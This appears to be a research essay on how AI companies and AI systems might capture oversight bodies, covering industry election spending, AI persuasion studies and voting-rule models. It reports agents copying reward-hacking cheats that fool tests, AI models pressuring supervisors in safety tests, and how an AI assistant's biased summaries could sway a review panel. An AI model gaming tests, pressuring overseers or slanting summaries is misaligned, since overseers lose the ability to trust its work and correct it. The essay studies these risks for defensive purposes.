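*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic forbade the nonprofit to spend its money on elections. The gift may still help the election effort indirectly. If it pays for policy work that other donors would have funded, those donors can give to the super PACs instead.

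Donors gave more than twice as much as the groups spent on candidates. Part of the difference is money for nonprofits, and part is still in the bank. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million and finished the election with just over $20 million. The table accounts for only $27.9 million of that roughly $80 million difference. The rest could include issue advertising, state races, running costs, or unpaid pledges.

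### $23 million for one seat

The most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th House district, in which Bores came second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

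This spending makes more sense as a threat to the other 434 House members, because it is far too much to pay for one vote. The sugar industry paid about $3,000 a vote in 1985. A threat is cheap only if people believe it, and a group formed in August 2025 had no record of punishing anyone. The network had a model in Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge describes how Fairshake built up a huge fund, used it to punish opponents, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties.

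Leading the Future got the election result it wanted in New York but not the policy, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. A legislator watching the race might have concluded that writing a law the industry dislikes is dangerous, but not that supporting one is.

We also can't tell whether the money decided the race. Public First spent almost twice as much as its rival and lost. Voters may have preferred Lasher for other reasons, or disliked AI money on either side.

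### What happened in November 2026?

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes Fairshake as using a "back the winners" strategy, giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. This rewards friendly members and makes the group look powerful. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group's overall win rate is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

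The widely reported election defeat of crypto and AI was mostly a defeat for crypto. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the two industries spent $250 million and that, by the next morning, their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had been called. Of that money, $64 million was crypto spending on a single Senate race in Ohio.

The AI networks' own results are easier to understand if we sort them by party. The table counts the general-election candidates that Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats. (Some of the money went to these candidates in their primaries.)

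| Network and candidates | Won | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public First, Democrats | 4 | 0 |
| Public First, Republicans | 1 | 4 |
| Leading the Future, Democrats | 1 | 0 |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | 0 | 3 |

These candidates ran for 12 seats, because the networks backed opposing candidates in one Florida district. Leading the Future's candidate, a Democrat, won there. Democrats won 11 of the 12 seats. The exception was Nebraska's Senate seat, where the Republican's main challenger was an independent. We could therefore have predicted all these results from the candidates' parties, without knowing who had spent money on which race. Gage also warns against reading too much into the results, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

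Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that industry groups had failed while pro-safety groups "won big". The first claim is fair. Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other general-election race, $4.8 million according to Stan, and lost. Hashim calls this the group's only competitive race, while Gage counts two more, in Montana and North Carolina, which it also lost. The second claim needs more qualification, because most of the Republicans Public First backed lost, and it also lost the New York primary on which it had spent the most.

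Two smaller groups that campaign against the AI industry's political influence, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, have a better claim to success. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, but that counts one Ohio senator twice. Nine of the ten people were Republicans running in a terrible year for their party. The national swing to the Democrats doesn't explain the defeat of the tenth, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, but that is only one race.

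The election may still have made the industry's threats less believable. White argues that Fairshake's power depended on legislators' fear of it, and Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of AI groups as well. Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a tougher AI law in early 2027. If it does, the new Democratic majorities will explain the law at least as well as reduced fear does. It would be better evidence of reduced fear if members who won easily in 2026, and whose own opinions haven't changed, became more willing to sponsor bills that the industry opposes.

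Leading the Future says it will return in 2028. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists AI companies' influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but classifies that influence as reversible.

### Who was the industry trying to reach?

Little of the documented money went where vote-buying models predict it would, to nearly indifferent members just before a close vote. The AI networks instead tried to influence who became a member, and then supported people who were already safe. Influencing a primary in a safe district resembles influencing an appointment, because the winner may hold the seat for decades and vote on many AI bills.

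Pivotal members still mattered. In the Senate, the ban's sponsor bargained with Blackburn, as the models would predict, but offered changes to the text rather than money. Such concessions don't appear in lobbying or election records.

Crypto groups focused more obviously on committees than the AI networks did. White notes that Fairshake's side spent $13.5 million to protect a member of the Senate Banking Committee, and that the industry spent $1.9 million in the race of a House subcommittee chair who oversaw digital assets. The AI networks spent the most on a race for an open seat, whose winner would start with no seniority on any committee.

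The industry may have got more for its money from the executive branch than from either. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on election spending, says the industry concentrated on the incoming Trump administration from late 2024 and turned to Congress only after it had seen "returns". The gifts and the favourable decisions are on record, but the link between them is inferred, and some of Trump's advisers favoured light regulation anyway.

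*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the directors of another industry group, Innovation Council Action, include executives from the investment firm of David Sacks, who has served as Trump's adviser on AI. Another director appears to manage Vice-President JD Vance's relationships with donors. These ties would make it easy for the group to get a hearing, but they don't show that anyone changed a decision.

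### Did rival companies oppose each other?

AI companies have partly served as each other's organised opponent, a role found in the vote-buying models. Anthropic accepted SB 1047 after amendments and its chief executive opposed the ban on state laws, while OpenAI took the other side both times. Public First, the second mover, formed a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, and the groups on its side went on to spend more.

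But its presence didn't deter Leading the Future from spending, though a strong enough last mover should deter its opponent. In New York both sides spent heavily. That fits Buzard and Saiegh's version of the model better, because nobody can be sure how a vote will go, especially in an election with hundreds of thousands of voters. In most other places the networks avoided each other.

The two sides also disagree less than their spending suggests. Both include companies that would gain from rules written to suit them. A large developer can afford compliance costs that would hurt a small one, and a developer that already runs extensive safety tests loses little if the law requires them. Competing companies can expose each other's bad arguments and make capture more expensive, but an oversight body can't rely on this competition to represent the public. If the main developers all wanted the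 same exemption, none of them would oppose it.

### Influence over the evidence

Most decisions about AI never reach a recorded vote. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry could capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy (which includes lobbying), 10 influence over academic research, and 9 control of information. The interviews show which methods worried experts in 2024, but they don't measure how often each method worked.

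*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) illustrates the concern about research with an article that called for evidence-based AI policy. The article didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. The five included a vice-president at Meta and founders of several AI companies. The article's arguments may be right, but a policymaker would want to know about those ties.

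Public comments, which US agencies must invite before making most rules, offer a better test. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. After removing short comments and mass mailings, they used language models to extract the evidence cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

Businesses' comments contained less evidence than those of most other groups, though they should contain more if companies win by flooding regulators with technical information. In comments of the same length, government bodies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Only private individuals cited less than businesses.

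Businesses also weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. Just 38 organisations produced 55% of all the self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. (In their discussion, Tran and colleagues say that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their results show universities doing so far more: 40% of the research they cited, against 16% for businesses.)

Companies may divide the work with their trade associations, which cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual firms. If so, counting the two separately makes the industry look less prepared than it is.

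The study counts citations, but a company's most valuable information may have none. A developer can tell a regulator, including in a private meeting, about unpublished test results or what a rule would cost it, and the regulator has no easy way to check either. Tran and colleagues themselves note that the industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

The study also doesn't measure whether comments changed any rules. Research on other subjects has mixed findings. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's comment at length mainly so it can defend its decision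 in court.

For AI, a researcher could compare the draft and final versions of the 40 proposals to see which requests the agencies accepted. Matching those changes to officials' meeting records would show whether the companies that cited little in public were supplying more in private.

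## What could an AI system do that a human lobbyist cannot?

An AI system can argue with every member of an oversight body at once, for a few cents each, and it may already be the assistant that summarises the evidence for them. But it has no lawful money, no votes to offer and few ways to make its promises believable, so most vote-buying models fit it badly. The models are a much better fit for a developer that uses AI, because the developer has money and legal standing and can use the AI to persuade members at little cost.

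| What the outsider may need | A developer that uses AI | An AI system acting for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of what each member thinks | Easier to get than before | Easy to get if members use it as an assistant |
| Contact with many members at once | Possible, if they will talk to an AI | Certain, if it is their assistant |
| Money | Yes | None of its own |
| Votes or campaign support | Yes, indirectly | No |
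| The right to apply, sue or appeal | Yes | No |
| A reputation for keeping promises | Often | Not yet |

Knowing the members better can by itself make a majority much cheaper to buy. In the seven-member committee, it cut the price from 80 to 25. An AI system can quickly read everything the members have published. If they also use it to think through a decision, it learns their doubts, which may not be in any public record.

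An AI system can approach supporters, opponents and undecided members on the same afternoon and give each of them a different argument, while a human lobbyist with one week before a vote has to choose whom to meet.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation about it with either a person or an AI, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table compares each group of human persuaders with a control group that chatted about something non-political.

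| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

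The AI's lead in persuasion seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart.

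A professional lobbyist might do better than the debaters did. The experiment blocked copying and pasting, so the debaters had to type everything during the conversation, whereas a lobbyist can bring a prepared brief.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This fading gives an oversight body little protection if the outsider can talk to its members just before a vote.

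A small difference in persuasiveness can make a larger difference to the chance of winning a committee vote. Among participants who at first opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person. Suppose the five opponents on the seven-member committee were just as likely to change their minds, and each decided independently. The developer would have about a 79% chance of winning the two votes it needs with AI, and a 35% to 55% chance with human persuaders. If the members were only a quarter as likely to change their minds, the chance with AI would fall to 11%.

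Persuasion can't replace payment if the outsider has to be sure of the decision, but it can make the remaining votes cheaper to buy.

Changing someone's opinion also may not change their vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most.

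### Getting people to listen

An AI is much less persuasive when it has to wait for a suitable moment in a conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot started arguing against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

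Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was barely detectable and a tenth the size of the open one.

One reason is that 40% of the covert group never saw the message, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics. Those who saw it weren't persuaded much either. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. The covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

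These results are more reassuring about elections than about oversight bodies. Most voters rarely ask a chatbot about basic income, but a safety committee that uses an AI assistant will ask it about the model under review, probably at length, so the problem of reaching people mostly disappears. When a member asks for the case for and against a release, the exchange is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one, though the member may not know that the assistant favors one side.

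The cost estimates also depend mainly on the cost of reaching people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by advertising. For the $74 figure, they spent $199.74 on social media advertisements and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Computing added only about $0.05 per conversation, so almost all of the money went to getting people's attention. They assumed that one conversation in 20 produces a lasting change of mind, so each change costs 20 × $3.68, or about $74.

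We shouldn't conclude from this that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot works as well in real life as in a survey, but that an advertisement works only 1% as well, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would bring the cost of advertising down to about $7 per voter. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer chatbots beat standard campaign advertisements in surveys, where the 2025 study had found the two about equal. That result still doesn't show how well chatbots work outside a survey.

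If an AI system already had a committee's attention, each conversation would cost only $0.05. But the committee has only seven members, so the developer can't make up for a low success rate by talking to thousands of people.

### Voters and donors are not trained overseers

None of these experiments tested people whose job is to judge AI systems. Overseers know more, discuss decisions with colleagues, and expect outsiders to have an agenda. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy relied less blindly on AI advice than the general public did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew little. Both results suggest that expertise helps, but the second suggests it doesn't help much.

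There is less evidence about officials. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the reply rates differed by only 2%. But the experiment measured replies, and a legislator's office may answer an email that has no influence on the legislator.

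A regulatory board in southern California provides a more worrying example. In June 2025 it rejected fees on gas heaters by seven votes to five, so two members switching sides would have reversed the result. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through a platform that advertises AI writing tools, when most proposals attract a handful. When staff tried to check a small sample, five people answered, and three of them knew nothing about the comments submitted in their names.

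Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that agency insiders thought the flood of comments almost certainly influenced the board. The title overstates the evidence, since nobody has established how much of the text AI wrote. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge it in court.

An AI system has no votes to offer, but it can write fake comments that make voters appear to care about an issue. In vote-buying models, such comments raise the accountability cost that members expect for voting the other way. This should work better on elected members than on appointed experts.

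### What an AI system lacks

Pivotal offers need believable promises, which are hard for an AI system to make if its developer may soon replace it. Members also can't easily tell whether a later version would keep an earlier version's promise.

The need for money is a weaker barrier, because an AI system could ask other people for it. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. However, £1 is a small amount, and people might be much less generous to an AI system's own cause.

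An AI system has no legal standing, so it needs a person or company to apply for a licence or appeal against a refusal. That helps the oversight body, because the intermediary has to follow disclosure rules and may reveal the arrangement. But an AI system could make threats without legal standing or money, and in published safety tests AI models have sometimes put pressure on a supervisor.

In Hall and Deardorff's model, lobbyists gain influence by doing work that legislators lack the staff to do. If every member of an oversight body has a capable AI assistant, members have less need for a company's lawyers and engineers, and some of the company's influence passes to whoever controls the assistants.

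### The adviser's discount

People tend to rely too much on automated advice and to discount information that contradicts it, a tendency called *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

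An outsider who pays members must pay each one separately, but one misleading summary can affect everyone who reads it. Suppose a summary makes the release look safer and so reduces each opponent's dislike of it by 20, or to zero if it was below 20. The capture cost for the seven-member committee then changes as follows.

| Votes needed | Capture cost without the summary | Capture cost with the summary |
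| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 65 | 20 |
| 7 | 235 | 150 |

Under majority rule, the summary alone is enough to win the vote. A higher threshold still makes the decision more expensive for the outsider, but the summary also saves the outsider more, because it influences every additional member the outsider needs.

Members would want to know who can influence the summary. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI could decide which positions it will argue for. The developer whose model is under review may also supply the oversight body's assistant. Users in the basic income experiment noticed a slight bias when the chatbot added arguments, but they might find it harder to notice when a summary leaves one out.

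### Three reviewers, one source

Members of an oversight body can look more independent than they are if they share an adviser. Suppose five reviewers decide by majority whether a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe one. Some reviewers form their own view, and the others adopt the conclusion of the same AI summary, which is also wrong 10% of the time.

| Reviewers who adopt the same summary | Chance that a majority wrongly approves | Sources an outsider must sway |
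| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9% | 3 |
| Two | 2.8% | 2 |
| Three | 10% | 1 |

If three of the five reviewers rely on the summary, it determines the outcome however the other two vote, though the minutes would still record five votes.

Giving each reviewer a different company's model helps less than we might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models often made the same mistakes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

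k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Human annotators did better, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions.

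Better models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

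Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence but less accurate decisions than using only the strong ones. A mixed group of 11 gave as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. An oversight body may have to choose between reviewers that are more accurate and reviewers whose errors are more independent.

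All these figures describe accidental errors, so they don't show that an argument designed to mislead one model would mislead the others, though shared blind spots make that more likely. An AI system under review may have another advantage. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

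Shared errors are also hard to notice because nothing looks wrong when two reviewers agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) suggests asking each reviewer about a claim and its exact opposite. A reviewer that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But this test misses cases where both reviewers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### When AI agents see each other's work

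Reviewers may also copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to study how cheating spreads. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so only code written to fool the test could pass it. Their instructions forbade such code.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

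In one experiment, cheating spread among agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, and that cheat was nearly always marked as rejected.

The agents that copied each other were writing code, not reviewing it, and the one AI reviewer did its job well, so this is only indirect evidence about oversight bodies. But a panel of AI reviewers is in a similar position if its members can read each other's past decisions. If one reviewer took a forbidden shortcut to approve a model, the others might follow, so an outsider might need to sway only one of them.

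Cheating does not always spread among agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and when the large networks worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The choice of model matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, if they came early enough. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut the number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But in another experiment, once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

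## Which rules make targeted influence more expensive?

Unanimity raises the cost of capture more than any other voting rule, but it can also keep the body from using what its members know. Secret voting, extra seats and voting in turn can each raise or lower the cost, depending on who holds members to account and whether the outsider has a rival. Some measures outside the vote, such as drawing the panel at random, look like better value, though they are supported more by reasoning than by evidence.

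### How many votes, and how many members?

In the model by Louis-Sidois and Musolff, members can't predict each other's votes. For seven members whose dislikes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formulas give these costs for guaranteeing a win.

| Votes needed, out of seven | All vote at once | Members vote in turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 2.33 |
| 6 | 2.38 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |

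For a body with *n* members and a threshold of *m* votes, the cost of swaying it is n/(n − m + 1) if members vote in turn. If they vote at the same time, the cost is *m* times the probability of getting exactly *m* yes votes from *n* people who each say yes with probability m/n.

When all members of a seven-member body vote at once, raising the number of votes needed from four to six doubles the outsider's cost, but raising it from six to seven nearly triples it. Under unanimity, a member who expects the others to accept knows their own vote will decide the outcome, so the outsider has to pay enough to offset the strongest dislike any member could have.

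A bigger body costs more to capture, but by much less than its size suggests. Here the threshold stays at four-sevenths of the members.

| Members | Votes needed | All vote at once | Members vote in turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | 1.18 | 1.75 |
| 14 | 8 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 28 | 16 | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| 70 | 40 | 3.84 | 2.26 |

If members vote at once, a body with ten times as many members costs only about three times as much to sway, because each member is less likely to cast the deciding vote. If they vote in turn, the cost hardly rises at all, because in a body of 70, the first 39 leave it to the last 31 to stop the proposal. At this threshold, voting in turn is better protection for a body of up to about 21 members, and voting at once is better for a larger one. This model leaves out the possibility that members voting in turn copy each other.

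Adding seats without raising the approval threshold makes a panel cheaper to capture. If a government adds three experts to a seven-member panel to speed up reviews but still requires four approvals, the cost of capture when all members vote at once falls from 1.18 to 1.00.

*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), which presents an earlier version of the model, recommends choosing members with different backgrounds and setting a high threshold. The combination matters because varied opinions alone can raise or lower the cost.

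So far we have assumed only one outsider. Morgan and Várdy (2011), in *On the buyability of voting bodies*, show that when interest groups compete, a larger body may be easier to buy than a smaller one. This might happen, for example, if the developer moves last. Suppose a defender of the current rule divides 60 equally among the members, and each member would need another 2 to offset their dislike of the developer's proposal. A single official would then cost the developer 62. On a panel of three, the defender can give each member only 20, so the developer needs to pay two of them 22 each, or 44 in total. A panel of seven costs about 42. The cost falls because the defender has to cover every seat, while the developer needs only a majority. By 15 members it is back up to 48, because the developer has to compensate more people for their dislike of the proposal.

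### Secret or public votes?

A public vote lets the outsider check that members voted as it paid them to, but it also lets everyone else see who voted badly. Dal Bó determines which effect matters more.

Three members decide by majority, and each loses 10 if a bad proposal passes. In a public vote, each member who votes yes also loses 4 by being held accountable, perhaps because they are less likely to be reappointed. The outsider promises each member 4 for a yes vote, plus another 10 if that vote is decisive. All three accept, so no single vote is decisive, and the outsider pays 4 each, or 12 in total.

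In a secret vote, the public sees that the proposal passed but not who supported it. Dal Bó assumes the public then blames all three members, so each loses 14 if the proposal passes, however they voted. The outsider can't see the votes either, so it can pay only for the outcome. It has to offer two members 14 each, or 28 in total.

Now suppose the accountability cost is 30. In a public vote, the same pivotal offers would cost 90, so the outsider would instead buy two votes outright at 40 each. In a secret vote, it also pays two members 40 each, so the capture cost is 80 either way.

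| Accountability cost | Public vote | Secret vote, and the public blames everyone | Secret vote, and the public blames nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 12 | 28 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 30 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

Under Dal Bó's assumption, secrecy raises the price if the accountability cost is less than twice the loss from the decision itself, and otherwise makes no difference. The last column drops that assumption. If people blame no one when an anonymous panel approves something bad, secrecy removes the accountability cost, and public voting protects better when that cost would otherwise be above about 7. An AI oversight body that votes in secret therefore needs someone who will hold the whole body responsible for its record.

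The gap between the costs of swaying secret and public votes is wider in larger committees. With seven members, a threshold of four and an accountability cost of 4, a secret vote costs the outsider 56 and a public vote costs 20. Dal Bó's general formula gives 28 for the public vote because it has the outsider pay all seven members, but paying five, one more than the threshold, is enough.

Dal Bó still sees a reason for legislators to vote in public when accountability is strong. Voters can then remove the members who sold out and keep the rest, so over time the legislature fills with honest members. Under a secret ballot, voters would throw out honest and corrupt members together and replace them with people who are no better on average.

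Publishing votes makes capture more expensive only if voters can recognise a bad vote. If they would reward a member for supporting a harmful proposal, publicity makes capture cheaper. Dal Bó notes that in 2004 the European Central Bank and the Bundesbank, whose members might feel pressure from their home countries or regions, kept their votes secret. The Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve, where such pressure was less of a problem, published theirs. This fits the theory, but five banks are too few to test it well. By the same reasoning, a panel of AI experts should vote in public if it mainly answers to other experts, and in secret if it mainly answers to people who can't tell a good safety test from a bad one.

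Morgan and Várdy reach a seemingly different conclusion, that secret ballots work well when outsiders compete but much less well when there is only one. The two results are compatible once we consider the kinds of offers outsiders make. In Dal Bó's model without accountability costs, a single outsider that makes simple offers pays 20 whether it pays for votes or for the outcome, so secrecy doesn't help. Secrecy helps against a single outsider mainly by preventing pivotal offers. *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies* also finds that voting bodies are especially vulnerable when payments can depend on both a member's vote and the overall count.

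A secret ballot also leaves attendance visible. Suppose three members favour a release, four oppose it, and a majority of those present decides. In an open vote, the developer would pay one opponent to switch. In a secret vote, it can't check how anyone voted, but it can pay two mild opponents to stay at home, and the proposal passes by three to two. Morgan and Várdy's *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (2012) finds that paying people to abstain is never the best plan under an open ballot. Under a secret one, the best plan combines it with paying lukewarm supporters to turn up. The paper concludes that secrecy leads more people to act against their real preferences and may make an election cheaper to buy.

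An oversight body can close this gap by requiring four yes votes no matter how many members attend. The developer then gains nothing by paying opponents to stay home. But a supporter's absence now has the same effect as a no vote, so an outsider who wants to block the release can pay supporters to stay away.

Members also have to believe that their votes are secret. *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy* (2024) reports that, under certain conditions, merely offering voters goods weakens their confidence in ballot secrecy. A safety committee that votes through its own company's software may have little confidence to begin with. Dal Bó points out that if the outsider can see the votes and the public can't, it would be better to publish them.

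### Letting members change the rule

A committee can get some of the protection of unanimity without requiring it for every decision. In another of Dal Bó's models, the members hear the outsider's offers and then vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for the decision at hand. Each of three members again loses 10 if the proposal passes.

| Votes needed to switch to unanimity | Capture cost |
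| --- | --- |
| Members can't switch | about 0 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 |

If the outsider makes ordinary pivotal offers, each member can see that the proposal will pass under majority rule. A vote to switch either makes no difference or saves that member 10, so all three vote to switch. To prevent this, the outsider has to compensate enough members to defeat the switch, which means one member if the switch needs all three votes and every member if any one of them can make the switch alone. The vote on the switch must be secret, because otherwise the outsider could use pivotal offers to influence that vote too.

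Letting any member demand unanimity is the most protective version but also the least practical. Every member could demand it and then vote no, so each would have a veto and decisions would be easy to block. Letting a majority decide whether to require unanimity seems a reasonable compromise.

Some bodies may not need unanimity. If two of seven members would never take money, a threshold of five votes means a bad proposal can pass only if all five of the others support it. Dal Bó suggests that legislatures already do something similar when they send a suspicious bill through an extra committee, which raises the number of people who must agree without changing the official threshold.

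Members could also make a pact before any outsider approaches them. In Dal Bó's example, everyone who votes no collects *t*/2 from each of the other two members. (If two members vote no, their payments to each other cancel out.) The capture cost is then the smaller of 2(10 + *t*) and 3*t*. It is 60 when *t* is 20 and 120 when *t* is 50.

The pact works like an accountability cost that members impose on each other. Political parties could enforce it more easily than expert panels, and regulators might well treat it as vote buying. It also may not protect the public, because members who can set *t* can choose it so that the outsider is only just willing to pay, and then share the proceeds.

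### What unanimity costs

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that requiring juries to be unanimous may lead them to convict more innocent people. Their reasoning also applies to reviewers who must all agree before a developer can release a system.

Suppose seven reviewers must approve a system unanimously. The system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each reviewer runs a separate check that is right 80% of the time. They consider both kinds of error equally bad. A reviewer whose check finds the system unsafe knows that their vote matters only if the other six approve. If those six followed their own checks, their six passes would easily outweigh one failure, so the reviewer should approve as well. But if everyone approved regardless of their checks, the approvals would be no evidence of safety. In equilibrium, a reviewer whose check finds the system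 unsafe still approves about 68% of the time.

| Voting rule and behaviour | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four votes, everyone follows their own check | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Unanimity, everyone follows their own check | 0.001% | 79% |
| Unanimity, everyone votes strategically | 12.5% | 37% |

When reviewers vote strategically, a unanimity rule leads them to approve more unsafe systems and reject more safe ones than majority rule does. Adding reviewers doesn't help, because under unanimity three would approve 7.9% of unsafe systems and 15 would approve 14.2%.

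Real people seem less calculating than the theory assumes. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many participants did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, describes a growing body of experiments in which people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts.

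The theory also assumes that jurors don't talk and that every trial ends in a verdict. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) allows for discussion and mistrials, and identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. If our seven reviewers shared the results of their checks and all voted with the majority, the rate of each kind of error would be only 3.3%, even under unanimity.

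So the information problem is a stronger reason to change how reviewers work than to give up on unanimity. Reviewers should compare results before they vote, and a deadlocked case should go to a new panel. These changes slow decisions down and don't make them any harder to block.

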